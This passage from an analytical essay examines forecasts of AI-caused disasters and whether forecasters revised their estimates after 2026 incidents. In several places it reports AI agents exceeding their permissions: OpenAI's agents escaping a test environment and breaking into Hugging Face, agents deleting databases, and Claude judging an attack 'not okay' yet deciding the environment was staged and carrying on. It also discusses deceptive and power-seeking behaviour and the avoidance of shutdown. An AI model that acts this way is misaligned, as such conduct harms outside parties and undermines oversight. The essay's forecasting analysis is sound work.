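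| Military targeting: Minab, February 2026 | Over 150 | No figure | Human error with AI-assisted targeting | Disputed | 150% | 300% | 15% |
| No AI: CrowdStrike, July 2024 | None known | $1–5.4 billion | Malfunction | None | 100–540% | 1–5% | 0.5–3% |

The Israeli strikes that used Lavender may have killed far more people in total than the strike on Minab, but there is no public death toll for individual strikes. The evidence that AI caused the harm is weak or disputed for the two events that passed a threshold, and strongest for events whose losses were small or unknown.

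### Which thresholds were met

Metaculus' smaller question requires a malfunction without human negligence, so neither Minab nor Binance fits. No event is a candidate for its larger question. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* describes a more permissive Manifold question, which counts misuse and stood at 32%. That question requires a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030, and Binance's loss was less than 4% of the damage threshold.

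The Minab strike comes closest to meeting the criteria in LEAP's question. The death toll was three times the threshold, and the dispute is over whether a strike that people approved was "AI-driven".

Manifold's yearly question also depends on whether planners without Maven would have chosen the school. Uncertainty about that makes N/A a likely result for 2026, if Eterevsky considers Minab at all. The 2025 question should resolve No. Manifold traders put the probability of Yes for that year at 15% in July 2025 and 8% in October, which would give Brier scores of 0.0225 and 0.0064 if it does resolve No.

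The loss-of-control market stays open until 31 December. The agents at Hugging Face behaved as the market's terms require, but nobody has shown a loss above $100 million.

Carlini's question has bands of severity, so a smaller disaster can still affect the result. Manifold traders gave a 14% chance to the band of 100 to 500 deaths, which would fit Minab, and 5% to the band of $1 billion to $10 billion, which would fit Binance. Neither event should count, though, because people were primarily at fault in both.

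### How the counting rule changes the answer

The death toll of the deadliest event depends most on whether military strikes are counted. With AI-assisted strikes included, the deadliest event killed more than 150 people. Excluding them leaves the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight, and excluding all intentional killings leaves the Xiaomi crash, which killed three.

A billion-dollar threshold would be much easier to reach if it counted losses over a year instead of from a single event. Americans reported losing $21 billion to cybercrime in 2025. If about 5% of that would not have been lost without AI, AI caused about $1 billion of damage that year. That share is plausible because many scammers now use cloned voices and faked pictures, but nobody has measured it. Based on published figures, a yearly total that counted only AI malfunctions would still be far below $1 billion.

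Yearly death tolls from AI depend heavily on how one counts deaths in the war in Gaza. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a forecasting question on whether AI will be "the cause of death of 10,000 people within a 1-year period" before 2070. The expert who suggested it had in mind an unforeseen accident or a malicious actor, but the question's wording isn't limited to those cases. Deaths from strikes that used Lavender could therefore count, although the evidence supports at most a figure in the thousands.

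Manifold's question on whether people will blame AI for 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 has no one-year limit. Six traders gave it a 73% chance in February 2026, so they apparently did not think the reports about Gaza had already settled it.

Counting falls in share prices would change almost every answer. The drop after DeepSeek's rise was five times the dollar threshold in Metaculus' larger question. When a reader of *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* asked whether that drop would count, the author found only two forecasting questions that did not explicitly exclude it. Both had very high thresholds, and the author thought even those were meant for more direct harm.

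The loss-of-control market is more exposed to this problem. Manifold counts "economic harm from market disruptions" among the damages. A company worth $1 trillion loses $100 million in value when its shares fall by 0.01%, which happens on most days for no particular reason. A trader would still have to show that the AI system's behaviour directly caused the fall.

### What the lack of a clear disaster proves

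In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance that an AI malfunction would kill 100 people or cost $1 billion before 2032. That left seven years. At a constant rate, the forecast implies

h = −ln(0.25)/7 ≈ 0.20 a year

and the chance of an event in the 1.9 years to early December 2026 is

1 − e^(−0.198 × 1.9) ≈ 31%

So even if the forecast was exactly right, there was a 69% chance that no event would have happened by now. The forecasters' mean was 64%, lower than their median, and implies a 24% chance of an event by now.

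If the rate instead rises linearly from zero, the expected number of events in the first t years of a T-year period is (t/T)² of the total. For the 75% forecast, the expected number by December 2026 is 1.386 × (1.9/7)², or 0.10, so the chance of an event by then is about 10%.

The table repeats both calculations for other forecasts, assuming that the rising rate starts from zero on the day of the forecast.

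| Forecast | Chance by early December 2026, constant rate | Same, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, smaller question, January 2025: 75% by end of 2031 | 31% | 10% |
| Metaculus, smaller question, October 2025: 80% by end of 2031 | 25% | 5% |
| Metaculus, larger question, December 2024: 25% by end of 2031 | 8% | 2% |
| Metaculus, larger question, October 2025: 40% by end of 2031 | 9% | 2% |
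| Manifold, yearly question, October 2025: 71% by end of 2030 | 23% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, June 2026: about 16% by 2031 | 2% | 0.2% |

Manifold's traders gave separate probabilities for each year, so we can check which assumption is better for them. On 30 October 2025, Manifold showed 8% by the end of 2025 and 25% by the end of 2026. If the 2026 risk was spread evenly over the year, the probability by early December 2026 was about 24%. This is almost the same as the constant-rate figure in the table, so these traders did not expect the danger to start near zero. Metaculus forecasters may have thought differently.

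The absence of a disaster so far should change people's minds only a little. A sceptic might have thought in January 2025 that there was only a 10% chance of a disaster before 2032. If the risk is constant over time, that view implies a 97% chance of no disaster in the first 1.9 years, compared with 69% for the Metaculus forecast. Someone who found the two views equally believable at the start should now give the sceptic's view a probability of about 59%. If the risk rises over time instead, that figure is 52%, barely above the initial 50%.

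Waiting until the deadline would help only somewhat. If no event qualifies before 2032, the same person should be 78% confident that the sceptic is right, because the Metaculus forecasters left a 25% chance of that outcome.

A single qualifying disaster would be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Manifold's traders had put the chance of an event by now at about 24%, and a sceptic might have put it at 3%. If Eterevsky decided that the Minab missile strike counts, the evidence would favour the traders by 8 to 1. Without any event, it favours the sceptic by only about 1.3 to 1. People's conclusions from the record so far therefore depend more on how they classify that strike than on the months without a qualifying event.

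### Forecasts about behaviour

Some forecasts about what AI systems would do came true much sooner than expected. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asks when an AI system will first get into systems outside its designated environment. In November 2025, the median answer from 16 forecasters was 20 November 2028, with only a 25% chance that it would happen before 8 April 2027. The median had been July 2028 four months earlier, so forecasters had moved the expected date back. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, 28 months before the November median.

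In April 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* gave an 88% chance of this happening by the 2033 deadline. Assuming a constant rate over time, that implied a 29% chance by July 2026. The Hugging Face incident may not count as "independently" gaining access, because hacking was the agents' task.

The two questions about AI behaviour in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin et al.) should probably also resolve Yes. Superforecasters gave the deception question, which has a deadline of 2030, an average probability of 32%, while experts gave it 66%. For the power-seeking question, which has a deadline of 2050, the figures were 38% and 54%. If the yearly chance were constant from mid-2023, the superforecasters' 38% would imply only about a 5% chance by July 2026.

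The experts would have better Brier scores on both questions (0.12 and 0.21, compared with 0.46 and 0.38 for the superforecasters), but only eight superforecasters and five experts answered each question. These experts were already worried about AI, so they would score better whenever something alarming happened, whether or not they had better judgment.

All four of these forecasts also seem to have come true because of one unexpected event, the Hugging Face incident, so counting them as four independent successes for people who worried about AI behaviour would be a mistake.

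Other forecasts about behaviour predicted dates that were too early. In spring 2023, soon after Auto-GPT appeared, 43 people on Metaculus forecast when someone would first use a system like it to do significant real-world harm (*When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported*, 2023). Their median was 5 May 2024, but the question was still unresolved in November 2025. The clearest early candidate for such harm is the extortion operation run with Claude Code, which Anthropic described in August 2025, well over a year after the median date.

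In December 2024, with three weeks left in the year, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) gave a 5% chance that this would happen before 2025. The question resolved No. If forecasters were considering only those three weeks, 5% was high, because the same rate over a full year would give a chance of more than 50%.

So behaviour forecasts were not consistently too cautious. They could come true sooner than harm forecasts mainly because most of them set no minimum for damage. Marcus's prediction of a first death linked to a chatbot was a harm forecast, but it came true on time because it required only one death. A fairer comparison would use behaviour and harm questions of similar difficulty, but forecasters rarely wrote such pairs.

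### Why agents' failures did so little damage

For hacking, a lack of capability seems a weak explanation for why the agents did not do more. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack with their safeguards off. Epoch AI wrote this after the event, when it was easier to see which evidence mattered, but the benchmark results predated the event.

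Limited access explains more, because the agents that deleted databases could not move money or control machinery, and Hugging Face's servers held data whose theft was unlikely to kill anyone. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the same OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment on other occasions without entering another company's systems. Maven, by contrast, was part of a process that ended in missile launches. The far higher death toll at Minab is consistent with the view that damage depends mostly on what an AI system is connected to, though a single case can't prove it.

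People also repaired much of the damage from lost files and stolen passwords at Replit, Railway and Hugging Face. They repaired less of the damage at Binance, and the deaths cannot be undone.

Luck is harder to rule out as a reason the damage was limited. The Hugging Face attack lost its main coordinators for no known reason, and the agents did not need to destroy anything to achieve their goal. Anthropic's models had a similarly narrow goal in their three break-ins. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Claude recognised in one case that its next step would be a real attack on the real internet and was "not okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

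An agent whose aim required destroying or selling what it found could have done far more harm with the same access. There have been too few incidents to estimate how likely that was.

Larger harms did not count because of how the thresholds were defined. Many question writers imagined a single disaster clearly caused by a malfunctioning AI system. The deaths linked to chatbots happened one or a few at a time, criminals committed the thefts deliberately, and the mistakes at Minab came from both people and software. Neither better nor worse access controls or backups would have made any of these events fit the questions.

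## Whether forecasters and researchers changed their estimates

Most published forecasts of AI disasters date from before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They show how estimates moved during 2025, but not whether that attack changed anyone's mind. The evidence since July is mainly opinion polls and public statements, few of which have an earlier figure for comparison.

### Forecasting sites in 2025

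The community prediction on Metaculus' smaller question (100 deaths or $1 billion before 2032) rose from 75% in January 2025 to 80% in October. The figure for the larger question (1,000 deaths or $200 billion) rose from 25% in December 2024 to 40% by October 2025.

Both increases are bigger than they look, because a forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without a disaster. The 75% forecast implied a hazard rate of about 0.20 a year. At that rate, the forecast would have fallen to about 71% by October. Instead it was 80%, which implied a rate of 0.26 a year, almost a third higher. The implied rate on the larger question doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.08 a year.

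But only 36 people forecast on the larger question in December 2024, and 41 in October 2025. Five newcomers with high estimates would move the median up two or three places in the ranked answers, and in such a small group that may be enough to explain the whole increase.

The estimates for the two questions also rose at different times. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, apparently written in early 2025, gives 80% for the smaller question and still 25% for the larger one. If a single alarming event had caused both rises, the estimates should have risen together. GTG-1002 can't have caused either rise, because Anthropic disclosed it only in November 2025.

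Prices for the nearest deadlines on Manifold's yearly question fell during 2025, which looks like declining concern. Most of that fall is what the passage of time should produce. In April 2025, Manifold gave a 15% chance of a disaster by the end of the year. If traders thought that risk was spread evenly over the remaining months, they saw an 88% chance of reaching 30 October without a disaster. A trader who learned nothing except that no disaster had happened should then have changed each price p to

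1 − (1 − p)/0.88

| Deadline (end of year) | Price in April 2025 | Expected on 30 October if only time had passed | Actual price on 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 3% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% | 25% |
| 2027 | 45% | 38% | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% | 47% | 54% |
| 2029 | 55% | 49% | 62% |
| 2030 | 71% | 67% | 71% |

The price for 2026 fell exactly as much as expected, and every other price ended up higher than expected. So traders seem to have become slightly more worried during 2025. But there was little trading. Manifold's prices were the same in July as in April, after trades worth only about 100 units of play money. By the end of October, it had recorded about 1,100 more units of trading and one more trader.

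The loss-of-control market moved the same way in spring 2026. Manifold's estimate of the chance that such an incident would cause over $100 million of damage by the end of the year rose from 22% on 19 April to 25% on 9 May, when the passage of time alone should have reduced it to about 20%. Three more people had traded by then, so the rise could also reflect their trades.

### Surveys of AI researchers

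Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the technology's future. In 2023 it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

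The doubled median exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents move from one to the other. Across three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If a few more had said 5%, the median would have stayed below 10%. The small rise in the mean probably better reflects how much opinion changed.

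Researchers disagreed with one another far more than the average changed between surveys. According to the quartiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents in December 2024 gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The results also depend heavily on who responds. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered an adapted version of the question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers in 2024, but only about 10% replied. Its staff think the survey probably under-represents people who work at the leading AI companies.

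AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, during public alarm about AI, but researchers had answered the survey 21 months earlier. That was before GTG-1002, the agents that deleted databases, the Minab strike and the attack on Hugging Face, so progress in AI is a more plausible cause of the rise than any of those events. Researchers in the same surveys also estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the year by which they gave this a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2042.

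However, expecting faster progress doesn't always raise estimates of risk. Between 2022 and 2023, that date moved from 2059 to 2047, but the median answer to a related question, about extremely bad outcomes, was 5% in both years. An automated trader on Manifold cited this as a reason to bet against an increase in the next survey.

### Surveys and polls in 2026

LEAP's Wave 9 closed on 10 June 2026, about a month before the Hugging Face attack. The Forecasting Research Institute said the next wave would be about AI's benefits, so it may not show whether the panel has become more worried about disasters.

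The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that combines forecasts from four leading AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On 10 September 2026, the combined forecast gave a 0.47% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by the end of 2050. LEAP's experts had given 0.3% and 2% in the spring.

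The forecasters were different and the questions were only similar, so the gap does not show an increase since July. The models' forecasts for 2050 also ranged widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute updates the dashboard regularly, so it could show how the models' forecasts change after the next incident.

The dashboard gives some idea of how faster AI progress would affect the forecasts. The models first forecast how capable the best AI system would be six months later. When each model then assumed a fairly high result (its own 75th percentile), its forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 went up. The increase for the group was a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

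Polls taken after July found widespread worry, but they had no earlier round to compare with. Kommersant's *Politico* reports a mid-September poll of about 2,100 American adults, in which 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48% wanted to pause development of advanced AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of 103 AI researchers surveyed in early October wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down.

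In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 34% of researchers preferred slower progress. The difference from the October figure is too small to mean much, because the October sample has a margin of error of more than nine points and the two surveys used different wording. If the incidents of 2026 had changed many researchers' minds, the gap would probably have been larger.

### The 2022 tournament and its first results

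The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had already tested whether arguments could change people's estimates. For four months, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons exchanged their reasons, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's estimates. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

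By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
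| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. Each of the four results favours the experts' view by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, together they would favour it by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all four, so the combined evidence is much closer in strength to a single result.

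These results cover only forecasts of AI progress, and someone who predicted that progress correctly could still have been wrong about whether AI would kill anyone. The experts' advantage also seems to come partly from expecting more change in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

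Across all 38 questions, the experts answering in their own fields and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the tournament gives no good reason to side with either the worried or the unworried. However, its results do support expecting faster AI progress, and people who think faster progress makes disasters more likely therefore have reason to raise their estimates of disaster.

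Later forecasts of progress show the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compares forecasts made since early 2025 with what happened. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so the economy had not yet changed as fast as test scores.

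### What forecasters said would change their minds

Some forecasters said in advance which events would change their estimates. The value of information of a question is how much a forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate of something else. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at p and the chance of some warning event at q. Their estimate would become p₁ if the event happened and p₀ if it didn't. To be consistent, they need

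p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

and a simple measure of the question's value is the expected size of the change:

q × |p₁ − p| + (1 − q) × |p₀ − p|

The superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* would have raised their average estimate of extinction from 0.25% to roughly 5.8% if AI killed more than a million people within a year against human intentions. One person with those views can't give that event a probability higher than about 4%, because that probability multiplied by 5.8% would then exceed 0.25%. If the probability is 1%, the expected change in the extinction estimate is only about 0.11 percentage points. A question about an event that would greatly change someone's estimate can therefore have little value if the event is unlikely.

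The same formula limits how much any warning event can raise a consistent forecaster's estimate. Since q × p₁ can't exceed p, the event can multiply the estimate by at most 1/q. The superforecasters gave 32% to the study's question on deceptive behaviour and 38% to its question on power-seeking, and the Hugging Face incident should probably resolve both as Yes. For a forecaster with those probabilities, the first Yes could multiply the estimate of extinction by at most about 3.1, and the second by at most about 2.6. The larger increase would raise an estimate of 0.25% to only about 0.8%.

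However, the early date could justify a larger change. The power-seeking question runs until 2050, so someone who had expected such behaviour in the 2040s learned in July 2026 both that the answer was Yes and that the behaviour had appeared more than a decade earlier than they expected. Nobody appears to have asked the eight superforecasters what they think now.

### The adversarial collaboration

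In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* to find questions that might bring two opposed groups closer together. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, and the 11 "sceptics" included nine superforecasters. They read, talked and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

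The median concerned participant's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start of the project to 20% at the end. The median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's position well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their estimates stayed so far apart.

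The participants then searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of this kind would change their estimates. If evaluators found nothing by 2030, the concerned group would worry less.

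Resolving one of the top questions was expected to narrow the gap between the two sides by about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair. If each resolved question closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving the disagreement would take about 14 questions. In practice it would probably take more, because the same event could settle several questions at once.

Much of the disagreement was about the timing of events well after 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450, a date so distant that incidents in the 2020s could provide little evidence about it. The two groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) of severe harm from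 AI over the next thousand years, which included extinction, major falls in population and very low well-being.

Learning how many AI capabilities progress, or what AI's near-term economic effects are, would do little to resolve the disagreement. The 2025 check on the tournament therefore has limited bearing on this dispute, because scores on mathematics tests were not the main thing the two sides disagreed about.

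The Hugging Face incident is closer to what the sceptics had asked for, because it was a real attack rather than a theoretical argument. But in its inquiry, METR did not find that the agents had copied themselves to other computers in a way that would let them keep running, and OpenAI could shut the model down. A sceptic could reasonably become somewhat more worried and still hold that the METR crux had not resolved Yes.

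### What people said after the July incidents

Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article says that people who predicted an AI catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. That changed in the two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher named Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction, and several well-known researchers supported him.

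One of them was Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The word "now" suggests that he changed his mind about timing, but "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 30%.

Others gave numbers, which *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects:

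- Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

If the risk is constant within each period, a 70% chance over three years is a 33% chance in the first year, and a 10% chance over ten years is about 1%. The estimate from the institute's four AI models was 0.01% for a catastrophe within 12 months, even though the deaths of only 10% of humanity would count as one. Williams's condition explains some of the difference, but people who follow the same news still disagree widely.

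Without earlier figures from the same people, these numbers can't show how much the incidents changed anyone's estimate. Hubinger might have said the same in 2024 if someone had asked. The incidents may mainly have made people more willing to speak publicly.

Statements that appear within days of each other also influence one another. The adversarial collaboration found that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. If each person is partly reacting to the others, five alarmed statements are weaker evidence than five independent ones. Reacting to a respected colleague can still be sensible, since the colleague may know something important.

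### Company leaders

Dario Amodei is one of the few people who made dated statements both before and after July. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance of what the Forecasting Research Institute describes as human extinction within the next few decades. A year later, according to Kommersant, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a "swarm" of runaway models could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

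The later warning has no probability, so it can't be compared directly with the 25%, but it does have a date and a size, which the earlier statement lacked. An event of that kind by September 2027 would exceed LEAP's $100 billion threshold. Such an event would also resemble the Hugging Face attack on a much larger scale, so the attack probably influenced how Amodei describes the danger, whether or not it changed his overall estimate.

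Insider.gr reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was open to slowing the company's development. Kommersant adds that he ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because of safety questions. A company gives up more by postponing a listing than by expressing concern, so the postponement is somewhat better evidence that he changed his mind. But it isn't a forecast, and companies delay listings for many reasons.

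It's difficult to tell whether incidents or advances in capabilities caused these changes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month, and Amodei's call for a slowdown was about AI developing faster than people's ability to control it. The Hugging Face attack also demonstrated capability, since weaker agents couldn't have carried it out.

### People who track progress

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. They and their colleagues revise their forecasts by comparing the scenario with measured progress. According to Todd, one of these updates found that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Progress in AI is driving the revisions here. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face would instead affect their view of how well companies control the systems they build.

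Todd also revised his forecasts because of AI progress. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025 he had concluded that the faster trend was real, and he says his forecasts improved.

Gary Marcus was right about chatbot deaths but has been less accurate about AI's capabilities. Todd reports that Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI would soon make major progress in mathematics. Todd says AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. This is a reason to trust Marcus less about what AI will be able to do, but it has little bearing on his warnings of harm, because a chatbot doesn't need to be good at mathematics to encourage a vulnerable person's delusions.

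### Reasons not to change an estimate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about claims made for AI, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. They reaffirmed this position in 2026, when they republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* and called the newer estimates "no more rigorous" in the introduction.

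They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster can also work out a probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which a government can't properly explain to the people its policies affect.

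If they are right, the incidents of 2026 can't provide the missing justification. Even an accident that killed many people would be weak evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and lose control of it. They limit the argument to existential risk, and Narayanan advises the LEAP project, which he considers extremely valuable. A forecast about 100 deaths or $1 billion is easier to justify, since large software failures provide a rough basis for comparison.

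The strongest objection is that policymakers have to act on some view of the danger, and leaving out a number doesn't make a vague view more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early evidence may arrive too late to help, but they complain that a precise percentage looks like the product of a tested method when it isn't.

Forecasters can also leave an estimate unchanged because they expected the incident. Someone who was already certain in June 2026 that AI agents would soon break out of a test and hack a company had no reason to change their estimate just because it happened. This applies equally to people who were very worried and to sceptics who thought such break-ins likely but containable. Details such as how long OpenAI took to notice could still give them reason to change it.

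Karger and colleagues suggest a worse reason, which is that some participants in the 2022 tournament looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because nobody could check their long-range forecasts for decades. In support of this, they found that people strongly convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The same people also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

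Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also disagreed about the concerned group's reliance on long theoretical arguments. One suggested that the group had little choice, since anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another agreed that this was probably why the group relied on them but didn't think it made the arguments more reliable. Most long arguments about the future turn out to be wrong, this reader wrote, so one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. Both points seem fair, but the tournament's results weaken the second, because superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress despite their good records.
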